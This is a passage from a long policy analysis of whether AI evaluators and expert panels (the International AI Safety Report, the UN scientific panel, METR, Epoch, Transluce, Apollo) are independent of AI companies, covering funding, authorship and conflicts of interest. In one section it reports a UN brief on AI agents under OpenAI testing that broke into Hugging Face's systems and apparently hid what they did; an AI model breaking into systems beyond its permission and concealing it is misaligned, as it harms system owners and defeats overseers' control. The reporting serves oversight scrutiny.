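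Byrne's committee lacks this power in its dispute with Anthropic. A company can't refuse the Commission just because the material is commercially sensitive. The Act instead requires officials to keep trade secrets confidential, so they could see evidence that the public never does. A company deciding whether to cooperate also has to consider what the Office could do if it refused, so some of the law's effect may show up as cooperation that looks voluntary.

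But the Act is poorly suited to checking claims about research speed. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and these models matter most to claims about research acceleration. If a company uses an unreleased model to improve its next one, the Office may have no clear right to examine it until a version goes on sale in Europe. The Office could ask about research automation as part of a released model's systemic risk, and Anthropic's own risk reports treat research automation as a risk. But a company could dispute whether the information was necessary.

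Compulsion can also weaken an evaluation, because testers need help setting up the model and access to versions without safeguards, and a developer threatened with a fine may provide only the minimum. CAISI got versions without safeguards by asking. The strongest arrangement is probably routine cooperation backed by a legal power that the regulator seldom uses. Britain and the United States have the cooperation, but no legal power to use when a developer refuses.

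### Public money and scarce expertise

Taxpayers' money frees these bodies from needing companies as paying customers. It doesn't give them enough people who understand the most advanced models.

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Coefficient Giving's October grant to Epoch AI was more than twice CAISI's annual budget, although it may have to last several years. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI had asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. OpenAI may well want competent testing, but it would be awkward for CAISI to owe a bigger budget to a company it tests.

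Because of the shortage, governments rely on evaluators that already work with AI companies. METR has a contract with the European AI Office that covers the Office's approach and technical methods for assessing the risk of losing control of AI, and that provides a small part of METR's income. The Office is therefore learning how to test from an organisation that depends on the goodwill of the companies the Office regulates and has powers to compel.

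Epoch AI has advised both the British science department and the AI Office. It says it prefers work it can publish but can't always publish its advice to governments on sensitive topics. Outsiders therefore can't check whether its private advice matches its public findings. METR, which the British institute helps to fund, also belongs to a consortium that NIST created.

If Britain, the United States and the European Union all conclude that models are improving at about the same rate, some of the agreement could come from METR's way of measuring tasks or Epoch's index, which officials in all three know well. Anyone who counted the conclusions as three independent findings could therefore overestimate the evidence. The British institute's own tests add the most new evidence, because its staff ran them on tasks that neither METR nor a developer wrote.

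Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that some White House officials and AI executives thought existing safety groups were too close to the top AI companies. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and that people from the companies are well suited to the work. Governments could instead turn to consultancies such as Booz Allen, a large defence contractor, which already evaluate AI for clients. They would have different social ties, but they have their own commercial interests, and testing a finished product for a client takes different skills from judging whether an unreleased model is speeding up research.

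According to Curi, the White House preferred to let the industry police itself. A government with this view is unlikely to pay for many testers of its own, and will depend more on evidence from the companies.

Joint testing is a cheaper way to reduce these problems. When the British and American bodies assessed Kimi K3 together, each government's staff could see how the other had run the tests, and Britain had less of a stake in the American lead. The two bodies had also jointly tested o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. If they did the same with the newest American models and published the results, officials in both countries could check American companies' claims as well as they can now check Chinese companies' claims.

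## The International AI Safety Report and the United Nations scientific panel

Few governments could run tests like the ones the British and American bodies ran on Kimi K3. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote in its *Preliminary Report* that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess the most capable models. Their officials rely on summaries of other people's evidence, and the two most prominent are the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel's work. Both are written by people who don't test models and can't demand records from developers. The summaries' value as a check on executives' claims depends on who writes them and where the evidence comes from.

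### How the Safety Report is made

Governments that met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 commissioned the Safety Report, and its first edition came out in January 2025. The second, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), appeared in February 2026 and covers evidence published before December 2025. The report's chair, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, helped pioneer the methods behind today's models and is one of the most prominent scientists warning that AI could cause a catastrophe.

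Bengio led 33 writers. After outside specialists had read early drafts, the full text went to advisers whom governments had nominated, 24 senior advisers (mostly professors), 18 companies and about 30 civil society organisations. The companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These reviewers could comment, but the writers and Bengio decided which comments to accept. The writers jointly had "full discretion" over the content and Bengio had "ultimate responsibility" for it, so it is unclear who would decide if they disagreed.

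No developer had a right to redact the text like the one Anthropic had for METR's assessment. Companies could still influence the text by persuading the writers, and readers can't see which reviewer prompted which change.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* had advisers nominated by 29 nations, the UN, the European Union and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, according to its abstract. They gave only technical feedback. China is one of the 29 nations and the United States is not, although most of the leading developers are American. This prevents a government with a strong interest in its own companies from influencing the text through a nominee. But US officials, who have the most power over those companies, may find the report easier to ignore.

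Britain has a larger role in the International AI Safety Report than any other country. Nine of the 14 people in the secretariat that runs the process work at the UK AI Security Institute, and the British Crown owns the copyright. The other five work at Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. There is no sign that British officials changed any findings. But the UK institute also tests models, so its staff were organising a review of evidence that included its own.

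### Who the writers work for

None of the 33 writers listed a developer as an employer. Ten worked for evaluators or for organisations concerned mainly with the risks of advanced AI or other extreme risks. The ten include Anson Ho of Epoch AI; Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; and Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, which studies the possible effects of very fast AI progress. Most of the rest were at universities or public research institutes.

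The contributor list gives current employers but not past ones, so an official reading it wouldn't learn that Girish Sastry, listed as "Independent", used to do policy research at OpenAI, or that David Duvenaud, listed under the University of Toronto, led a team at Anthropic before returning to the university. Neither fact is secret, and both men presumably know more about developers because of this work.

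The writers also include people who doubt the more dramatic forecasts, such as Sayash Kapoor of Princeton. *AI as Normal Technology*, which he wrote with Arvind Narayanan, one of the senior advisers, argues that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that benchmark scores are a poor guide to how useful a model is. Another senior adviser, the economist Daron Acemoglu, expects modest productivity gains. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who both fear that humans could lose control of AI, were also advisers.

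The text partly reflects the sceptics' view. Bengio and colleagues returned several times to an "evaluation gap", meaning that scores on tests before release often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice. They also wrote that current systems lacked the abilities needed for humans to lose control of them, which suggests they weren't trying to alarm readers. But Kapoor's name on the report doesn't show that he agrees with any given sentence, because under the disclaimer the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of anyone in the writing or advisory groups, including Bengio.

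The review was less external than the number of reviewers suggests. Five of the civil society organisations that commented also employed one of the report's writers: SaferAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Alan Turing Institute and the Carnegie Endowment. About 70 more people commented informally, including Epoch's director Jaime Sevilla, James Manyika of Google and Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind. The acknowledgements list these people's names but not their employers.

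The contributor list and the account of how the report was made contain no declarations of interest and no rule about when a writer should step aside. They also don't identify who drafted which section, so a reader can't tell whether Ho wrote about Epoch's data or Stix about the value of outside testing. METR, with far fewer people, disclosed a team member's talks with Anthropic about a job. The Safety Report could easily print a short declaration for each writer and name the people behind each chapter.

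### Five claims and their origins

The Safety Report contains new scenarios and forecasts, but most of its evidence comes from other people's work. Officials are likely to repeat five of its claims about what AI can do now and what it may do by 2030.

Bengio and colleagues report that leading systems reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The companies announced this result themselves. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported 35 points out of 42, with models that were not on sale. The contest's own graders marked Google's answers, while three former medallists chosen by OpenAI marked its answers. Both companies published the proofs, so any mathematician could check them. The academic project MathArena gave the same problems to models already on sale, and the best scored 13 points, below the 19 needed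 for a bronze medal. The gold-medal result was true of unreleased models but not of those the public could use, a gap similar to the one between OpenAI's two FrontierMath scores for o3.

According to the Safety Report's summary, AI agents can reliably complete some tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. This matches METR's measurements at an 80% success rate, which is stricter than the 50% rate METR usually uses for time horizons. By METR's formula, with a β of 1, a model that completes 80% of half-hour tasks has a 50% horizon of two hours. An official who compares the Safety Report's half hour with another source's two hours could therefore wrongly conclude that the sources disagree.

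**Science.** Systems now answer PhD-level science questions as well as specialists do, according to the introduction. This claim usually rests on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions that researchers at New York University wrote with colleagues at the developers Cohere and Anthropic. Developers report their own scores, and Epoch AI also runs the test itself, so outsiders have checked this claim more thoroughly than the other four.

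Bengio and colleagues write that an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software in one cyber security competition. That figure matches the first results of a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which the finalists' systems together found 54 of 70 flaws that the organisers had planted in real programs. If this is the source, the summary credits one agent with the combined work of several teams and omits that the flaws were planted. Neither mistake would have anything to do with money or access. Authors can lose details like these when they shorten sentences, and even more than 100 contributors may not notice.

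According to the summary, AI progress between now and 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. The scenarios behind this come from the OECD, and other forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects and studies predictions. Neither organisation develops AI. But one reason for expecting continued improvement is that companies have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on data centres, which reflects what developers expect.

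One of the five claims began as company announcements, and another as an evaluator's measurements of models it could access partly through developers. A third rests on a largely academic test that Epoch has rerun, a fourth probably on a government contest, and the fifth on an international organisation's scenarios. Developers therefore supplied less of this evidence than critics of such reports might expect, but they were most involved in the two claims that bear most directly on the speed of progress, those about mathematics and software.

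The software figure also goes out of date quickly. At the tenfold yearly growth that METR now reports, half an hour at the end of 2025 would become about five hours a year later. An official who uses the Safety Report in December 2026 to judge a claim about current models could be wrong by a factor of ten, a much larger error than any bias anyone has alleged among the writers.

### Marking company evidence

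The International AI Safety Report marks references that come from AI companies with an asterisk. In its opening table of examples, 29 of the 38 systems have one. This is not surprising, because a company is usually the best source on what it has released.

The asterisk is useful, but it misses some company research. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules, comes from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, and PaLM-E is a robotics model from Google. Neither paper has an asterisk. Both appeared in a journal or at a conference, so the asterisk seems to cover companies' own publications and unreviewed papers by their staff. It is reasonable to treat peer-reviewed papers differently, although peer review doesn't make authors independent of their employer. The asterisk would also not mark work by a nonprofit such as METR, even when METR could test a model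 only because the developer agreed.

A larger weakness is that the summary contains no reference numbers, so it has no asterisks. Officials with little time will read the summary, which gives the Olympiad result without indicating its source. In a few places the summary does identify sources in words, as when it attributes the evidence that state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks to "security analyses by AI companies". A few words could have done the same for the Olympiad result.

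### The UN panel's rules

In *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the UN General Assembly created a panel of 40 experts to review research on non-military AI. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. Candidates had to disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. Donors may support the panel if their contributions are made public.

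The resolution doesn't require the UN to publish members' disclosures, and it has no rule on when a member must stay out of a discussion. It also left open how the panel would settle such matters. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, by experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, contrasts the panel with the equivalent bodies on climate change and biodiversity, where a plenary of member states decides on rules of procedure that cover conflicts of interest.

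More than 2,600 people applied to join the UN panel. The UN's digital office, its telecommunications agency and its cultural agency, UNESCO, reviewed the applications, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. He then recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. An American diplomat complained about "the nontransparent way" the panel was chosen, according to the Inquirer. Ukraine abstained because of the expert Russia had nominated. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* quotes the Ukrainian delegate, who saw a possible conflict of interest in the nominee's links to a state-owned bank.

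The expert, Andrei Neznamov, is a managing director at Sberbank, which also develops AI models. The UN's *Panel Members* page lists four more members who work for large technology companies: Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel of Meta, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft and Silvio Savarese of Salesforce. Developers could comment on drafts of the Safety Report, whereas the UN panel includes their employees as authors. Five of the 40 members can't outvote the rest, and they bring knowledge that most academics lack, but an official would have good reason to ask what they did when the panel discussed their employers.

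States have less control over the AI panel's findings than over the UN's climate reports, whose main summary governments approve line by line. The panel's findings need no UN review or approval, according to the UN's *FAQ*. The UN's digital office helped review the candidates for the panel and now coordinates its secretariat, a job that member states had been unwilling to give the office, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. To protect the panel's independence, the staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on questions of substance.

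### The first UN report

The panel met for the first time in March 2026 and released its preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The UN (2026) expects a first comprehensive report in 2027.

The panel was blunt about companies' control of the evidence. Government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share, it wrote, and without independent testing of the kind that drug and aircraft makers face, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". But its own account of progress uses much of the same evidence:

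| Measure | What the panel reported | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test | Best score up from 8% to 45% in 16 months | Chart adapted from Epoch AI's data |
| GPQA Diamond, the hardest GPQA questions | Up from 36% in 2023 to about 95% | Chart adapted from Epoch AI's data |
| FrontierMath | Up from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026 | Chart adapted from Epoch AI's data; OpenAI paid for the test |
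| Mathematical Olympiad | Several systems at gold-medal standard | Developers' announcements |
| Length of software tasks | Doubling every four to seven months | "One study", whose measure matches METR's |

The panel's summary of FrontierMath results omits a detail from its source, the version of the test behind the 19% starting score. The 88% final score must come from the corrected version, because errors in the original limited scores to about 57%. If the 19% came from the original version, the comparable starting score is about 33%, and the rise was about 55 points instead of 69. Neither the passage nor the chart mentions OpenAI's role in the test.

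The range for software tasks is also wider than it looks. Doubling every seven months means growing about 3.3 times in a year, while doubling every four months means growing eight times. An official planning for 2028 would prepare quite differently for each rate.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in general terms in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. They write that the panel calls developers' self-assessment a weakness, then relies on "developer-produced and developer-adjacent evidence" without explaining how it corrects for that weakness. They are right that the explanation is missing, and unlike the Safety Report, the panel doesn't mark its company references at all. Some of these references concern the work of members' employers, including a post about a Sberbank model and Meta's paper on its Llama models.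 They are listed beside papers on open models from many countries and probably do no harm there, but published declarations would let readers check such connections for themselves.

Tucker and colleagues also note that the panel named its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions, but they say this isn't evidence of capture. Virginia Dignum, who co-wrote the article, served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, and the website that published the article has received Omidyar money. Both facts appear beneath the article, which gives readers more disclosure than the UN has given about the panel's 40 experts.

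Critics also disagree about which way the panel leans. Tucker and colleagues think it gives catastrophic risk too much space, and note that this matches the research of some of its best-known members. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, complains that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train the systems, which would tend to understate developers' responsibility. Both criticisms could be right about different passages.

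### Conflicts of interest in September

On 21 September the panel released its first short brief, about AI agents that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, while OpenAI was testing them. According to the UN's summary, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief concludes that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do.

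The panel has one member each from Microsoft, a large shareholder in OpenAI, and from Google DeepMind and Meta, which compete with OpenAI. Neither the founding resolution nor the UN's account of its safeguards says whether these members should have recused themselves. The Microsoft tie evidently didn't stop the brief from criticizing OpenAI sharply. The brief's conclusion about training methods also applies to OpenAI's competitors, so it is hard to read as an attack on a rival.

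At an event the same day, a reporter asked Barral about warnings from former developer staff that AI could kill everyone. One warning came from an engineer who had left Barral's employer, Google DeepMind, in July. Barral replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to New Vision's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026). An outsider might reasonably wonder whether she was speaking as a scientist or as a company executive. But Maria Ressa, the journalist who chairs the panel with Bengio and doesn't work for a developer, also criticised the way people talk about AI risk. Bengio asked for a clear line between what scientists know and what they can only plausibly extrapolate. The panel members' views seem to differ less by employer than their affiliations suggest.

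Four days later, the British news site Byline Times published an investigation, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026). It alleged that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it has assessed, naming OpenAI and Anthropic in the headline. It also reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. No UN statement or report from another news organisation has come to light that confirms either the ties or the acknowledgement.

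Some overlaps of this kind were already public. LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio set up in 2025 to develop safer AI, has received money from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, and from Coefficient Giving, which gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Donors who once backed an AI company may not want the critics they fund to go easy on it. If such donors have an influence, it is more likely to be on how seriously people take the risks and how fast they think AI is advancing.

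The reported acknowledgement may also mean less than the headline implies. The resolution requires members to declare their interests, so the UN would expect some of the 40 to have declared conflicts. Acknowledging those conflicts does not amount to admitting that they affected the findings. The UN says publicly that disclosure helps to keep the panel's advice impartial, but it does not publish the declarations, so outsiders cannot compare them with what Byline Times reported.

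Tucker and colleagues list three workable arrangements at other bodies. The European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of its experts' declarations, the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports, and the UN's climate panel keeps declarations confidential but has a standing committee review them. Any of these would have made the September dispute easier to settle, and a searchable database would probably have prevented it.

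### What a large group can correct

Wide authorship is best at reducing personal bias. Suppose 33 writers each misjudge the speed of AI progress by about 10%, some overestimating it and some underestimating it, and all use data that are off by 5%. One writer alone would typically be off by about 11%. Averaging the 33 views reduces the personal error to under 2% but leaves the 5% data error unchanged, so the group would be off by about 5.3%. With 99 writers, the error would still be 5.1%.

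Averaging works less well when the writers lean the same way. If ten of the 33 writers judged progress to be 10% faster than it is, and the others were right on average, the group's figure would be 3% too high, which is small compared with the uncertainty in most measures of AI progress. But writers don't draft a report by averaging their views, and a chair or lead writer has more influence than the other writers, so disclosure matters most for chairs and lead writers.

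A second report helps only if it brings new evidence or new assessors. The UN panel brings new assessors, most of them from outside the small circle of AI evaluators and many from countries with no leading developer. But Bengio chaired the Safety Report and co-chaired the UN report. The UN panel members Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf were senior advisers to the Safety Report, and Balaraman Ravindran, also on the panel, is among its listed authors. Mila says several people from its community contributed to the UN report too. The Australian government's page on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists Liming Zhu as the country's nominee. Zhu works at CSIRO, the national science agency, which also employs the UN panel member Qinghua Lu.

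Both texts use the phrase "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting before the evidence is in and waiting until it is too late. On the speed of progress, they rely on much the same Olympiad results and the same kind of task-length measurements, so their agreement shouldn't make an official much more confident.

Neither group could have found what METR found at Anthropic. In February, Bengio and colleagues mentioned that AI speeding up AI research might make progress accelerate, but they had no access to the companies' internal records on that question. The UN panel's mandate is to review existing research. It may consult outside experts informally, but the resolution gives it no right to ask developers for data, so its 2027 report will depend on what companies and their evaluators have published by then.

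## Who pays the evaluators and where their staff come from

Both expert panels took much of their evidence about the speed of progress from METR and Epoch AI. An official who reads only the panels' reports therefore still depends on who funds those two organizations and where they hire.

### Donations, disclosed gifts and fees

METR is funded by donations, apart from a small contract with the European AI Office. Its first large sum came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at the conference organisation TED. METR also acknowledges support from Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It takes no money from AI developers and refuses donations that their employees make or direct.

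METR takes no income from the organisations that most want its services, which makes it harder to hire staff. Its founder, Beth Barnes, writing as elizabethbarnes on the Effective Altruism Forum, explained that METR needs people who might otherwise work for developers and has to compete with those developers on pay.

METR's rule also covers only employment, so people who have invested in a developer can still give. Schmidt Sciences is the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Anthropic's announcement of its first funding round in 2021 named him as an investor. He may have sold his shares since. METR also takes money from pooled funds, which collect gifts from many people and choose the recipients. If an Anthropic employee gave to one of these funds without naming METR, the rule might not apply.

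Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining how AI models behave, accepts the gifts that METR refuses, and it publishes the amounts. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. All of it was unrestricted, and none came from the companies. Transluce allows itself to charge developers for evaluations but had not done so by November 2026, when it last updated the policy. It refuses money that would give a funder editorial control, and it keeps anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer, including through a spouse, away from evaluations of that developer's models.

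Readers can't tell from the 32% figure how many people gave. With only one or two donors, Transluce could lose as much as a third of its income if one stopped giving, but with 50, no single donor would have much leverage. The figure may also understate how much money came from Anthropic shares, because Transluce counts donors as employees only if they worked for a developer when they gave. Someone who resigned in December and donated shares in January would count as an ordinary donor.

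Apollo Research says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it generally charges clients fair market value. It won't take work if the payment depends on the result, and it won't take other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. It argues that larger industries pay their evaluators and that AI should too.

Even if an evaluator's fee doesn't depend on its findings, a harsh report could cause it to lose the next contract. An evaluator whose only income is $1 million a year from each of three developers would lose a third of that income if one of them left. Apollo doesn't state in its norms how much any developer pays, so readers can't tell how large this risk is.

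| | METR | Transluce | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment from developers | Refuses it | Allows it, none for evaluations so far | Charges market fees |
| Gifts from developers' staff | Refuses them | 38% of 2025 revenue | Published norms don't mention them |
| Free computing from developers | Uses a lot | Allows it and discloses it | Published norms don't mention it |

However they are funded, all three organisations need developers to give them access. But Transluce can do more of its work without permission, because it studies many models that anyone can use.

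An evaluator may also have an investor that competes with the company it assesses. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, is one of the outside assessors that OpenAI announced in November 2026. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over it. As OpenAI's competitor, Anthropic might welcome bad news about OpenAI, while Goodfire, as a young company, presumably wants OpenAI to renew the arrangement. An outsider can't easily tell which pressure would be stronger.

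Apollo may face similar questions because in January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that has a stated public purpose and can sell shares. Its norms bar the organisations it evaluates from investing in it, but do not mention those organisations' backers.

### Coefficient Giving and the Anthropic shares

The largest donor in this field is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, it began as a giving vehicle for Good Ventures, the foundation that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, launched in 2011. ProPublica's summary of the foundation's tax filings, *Good Ventures Foundation*, shows that it had $7.94 billion in assets in June 2024 and had paid out $377 million in the preceding year.

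Most of this money is unrelated to AI evaluation. The foundation spent $203 million on international development, including malaria control, in 2024, according to the OECD's *Development Co‑operation Profiles*. But the field of AI evaluation is small, and sums that are minor for the donor can decide whether an evaluator exists. When Apollo started in 2023, it had eight researchers and engineers and was $1.4 million short of its first-year budget. Open Philanthropy supported it that June and later gave it another $2,178,700 for general support. Epoch AI gets nearly all its listed donations from Coefficient.

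The same donor pays for policy advice. GrantExec's *Good Ventures Foundation* extracts the largest grants from a filing whose total assets match ProPublica's figure for June 2023:

- $17.9 million to Georgetown University for its Center for Security and Emerging Technology
- $11.8 million to the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology specialists in federal agencies and congressional offices
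- $10.5 million to RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government

An official in Washington could ask a Horizon fellow to explain an Epoch chart, and the same philanthropy would have helped fund both the fellow and the chart. The fellow's confidence in the chart is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems, though the shared funding doesn't make the chart wrong.

Moskovitz was also one of Anthropic's earliest investors. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times article published the day the company went public in November 2026. The article reported that Moskovitz had been a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board and that his investment was expected to be worth billions. He told the Times that he and Tuna had invested to promote safety, and he has written on social media that AI and Anthropic are moving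 too fast for society to control.

The most widely shared version of this story is hostile and much less careful. It comes from Kevin Bass, who in September posted what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances (Bass, 2026). He alleged that Moskovitz had put Anthropic stock into Good Ventures, that the stock, worth $500 million in early 2025, was now worth more than $7.7 billion and made up most of the foundation's portfolio, and that METR depended on it financially. He concluded that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll".

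Parts of Bass's account have support elsewhere. Bak-Coleman, a critic of the evaluators' funders, also writes that some of the billionaires have reportedly transferred their stakes to charitable vehicles, and he links to a Forbes profile of Moskovitz and Tuna. The $7.7 billion figure is harder to confirm. ProPublica's summaries end in June 2024, before the transfer that Bass describes, and they don't break down the foundation's investments. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and at almost $1 trillion by June 2026, a rise of about sixteenfold. Scaling up the stake's old value of $500 million by the same factor gives $8 billion, which is close to Bass's figure. New shares that Anthropic issued in the meantime would make the true figure somewhat lower.

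Even if the $7.7 billion figure is right, the stock would be about half of the foundation's assets, assuming its other assets stayed at their June 2024 level, so "most of the portfolio" is also doubtful.

The claim about METR is the weakest. METR doesn't name Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures among its supporters, though its list ends with "many others", so the omission is not quite proof. Gyges makes a better-informed case: METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which Open Philanthropy funded, and more recently received $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient had paid for. Gyges suspects that Coefficient and RAND understood from the start where the money would go, but admits having no proof. The $10.5 million grant to RAND in the tax filing is probably not the source of METR's $10 million, despite the similar amount, because Good Ventures made that grant before METR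 became a separate organisation and the filing describes it as general support.

Bass's argument fits Epoch much better than it fits METR, though METR's headline measurement of Anthropic used a version of Epoch's index. If the vehicle that holds the Anthropic shares pays for Coefficient's grants, the budget of Epoch's main donor rises and falls with Anthropic's share price. The incentive is large on paper, since a 1% rise in the price would add $77 million to a $7.7 billion stake, and $77 million is more than Coefficient has given Epoch since 2022. Moving the shares to a charity means that Moskovitz can't spend the gain on himself, but the charity's grantees could still benefit. There is no sign that anybody at Epoch has acted on this incentive, and Epoch's published trend is easy to recompute. It would still be reasonable for Epoch to mention the shares wherever it reports on Anthropic's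 models.

Holden Karnofsky is another connection between funders, evaluators and AI companies. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, the field's largest donor, with Moskovitz and Tuna, helped to direct it, and sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had hired him. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. While still at Open Philanthropy, he disclosed that she intended to donate 80% of her Anthropic shares, though the pledge wasn't legally binding. METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports. Its early work thanks Karnofsky by name, according to Gyges.

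### Tallinn, FTX and the money to come

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. He has long funded work on extreme risks, and he reported making about $51 million in grants in 2024. Part of this money goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants for Tallinn and a few other donors to pay for.

METR's listed sources of money include recommendations from a fund whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic. METR's critics have concentrated instead on Moskovitz, who doesn't appear on the list. METR's page doesn't say which donor paid for the grants the fund recommended or how much they were worth. It is also unclear how much of his Anthropic stake Tallinn still holds, and this might not be disclosed even if Anthropic went public. American companies that go public have to name their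 directors, senior executives and anyone with more than 5% of a class of shares, but a smaller investor's holding can stay private.

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, also backed effective altruist causes. Fortune reported that FTX had invested $500 million in Anthropic and that its bankruptcy estate sold the stake for $884 million in 2024 to repay customers.

These donors don't fund every evaluator. Taxpayers pay for the British and American testing bodies, and Coefficient is not among METR's named supporters. Transluce's policy gives the shares of its funding that come from developers' employees but doesn't name its other donors. So critics who say a single source funds all evaluation are overstating it, though Epoch and Apollo both received substantial sums from Coefficient.

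Philanthropic funding for evaluators may soon grow much larger. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares and that its seven co-founders intend to give away 80% of theirs. At the June valuation, 5% would be worth nearly $50 billion, about six times what Good Ventures owned in mid-2024. Many employees plan to donate as well. METR has ruled out gifts from current Anthropic employees, so evaluators with looser rules will probably gain the most. If officials want evaluators to be able to turn down Anthropic money, other funders will have to offer comparable sums.

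### Moves, offices and marriages

Barnes founded the field's best-known evaluator after three years at OpenAI. TIME reported that she left in 2022 because she thought a neutral outside organisation should develop tests. She described herself as one of the company's most openly critical employees.

People have moved in most of the possible directions since:

- **From a developer to an evaluator.** Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on the May 2026 report that covered OpenAI. Bak-Coleman notes that the disclosure checklist in that report doesn't mention his old job.
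- **From a donor to an evaluator.** Ajeya Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy for years before joining METR.
- **From consulting to evaluating.** Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on persuasion and is a listed contributor to the system card for its model GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report on how models, including GPT-4o, respond to people with mental health problems.
- **Through several organisations in turn.** Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight, had worked at OpenAI, at the Georgetown centre that Good Ventures funds, and at Longview Philanthropy, which runs one of the pooled funds that support METR.

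*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) collects cases like Hedley's by tracing the members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve evaluation groups. Bak-Coleman also found that Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member, had been a founding adviser to Transluce. He built his map of these connections with a lot of help from AI and invites corrections, but the individual cases mostly come from the organisations' own pages.

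Such moves can bias an evaluator towards a developer, because someone who wants a job there has a reason to go easy on it, and someone who has just left may still own its shares. But a former employee may also be biased against the company, so an official can't tell from a CV which way a bias runs. Wired reported in 2025 that Cunningham had told colleagues as he left OpenAI that its economic research was drifting towards advocacy, which makes him unlikely to favour the company.

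Staff overlap also reduces the number of separate opinions. METR's page now lists Ryan Greenblatt, known for his work at Redwood Research, among its technical staff. Redwood had publicly doubted Anthropic's productivity figure, which at the time was a check from a different organisation. Future agreement between METR and Redwood will be weaker evidence than before.

People who never changed jobs are connected by friendships and by the shared offices that Gyges objected to. In September 2026 Curi reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who had just joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Christiano also founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR started, and led AI safety work at CAISI's predecessor. Curi added that an Anthropic employee had recently left for METR.

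A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. That answers the most serious version of the charge, that someone was investigating a company their spouse helped to govern. But boards usually talk to candidates for weeks before appointing them, so the investigation could have overlapped with those talks. METR could settle this by publishing the dates. Transluce's published rule might not cover such a case, because it requires someone to step aside over a spouse's significant financial interest in a developer, and a seat on a nonprofit's board need not involve one.

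### Too close to the companies, or too worried about AI

Critics combine these facts into two accusations, which imply different errors.

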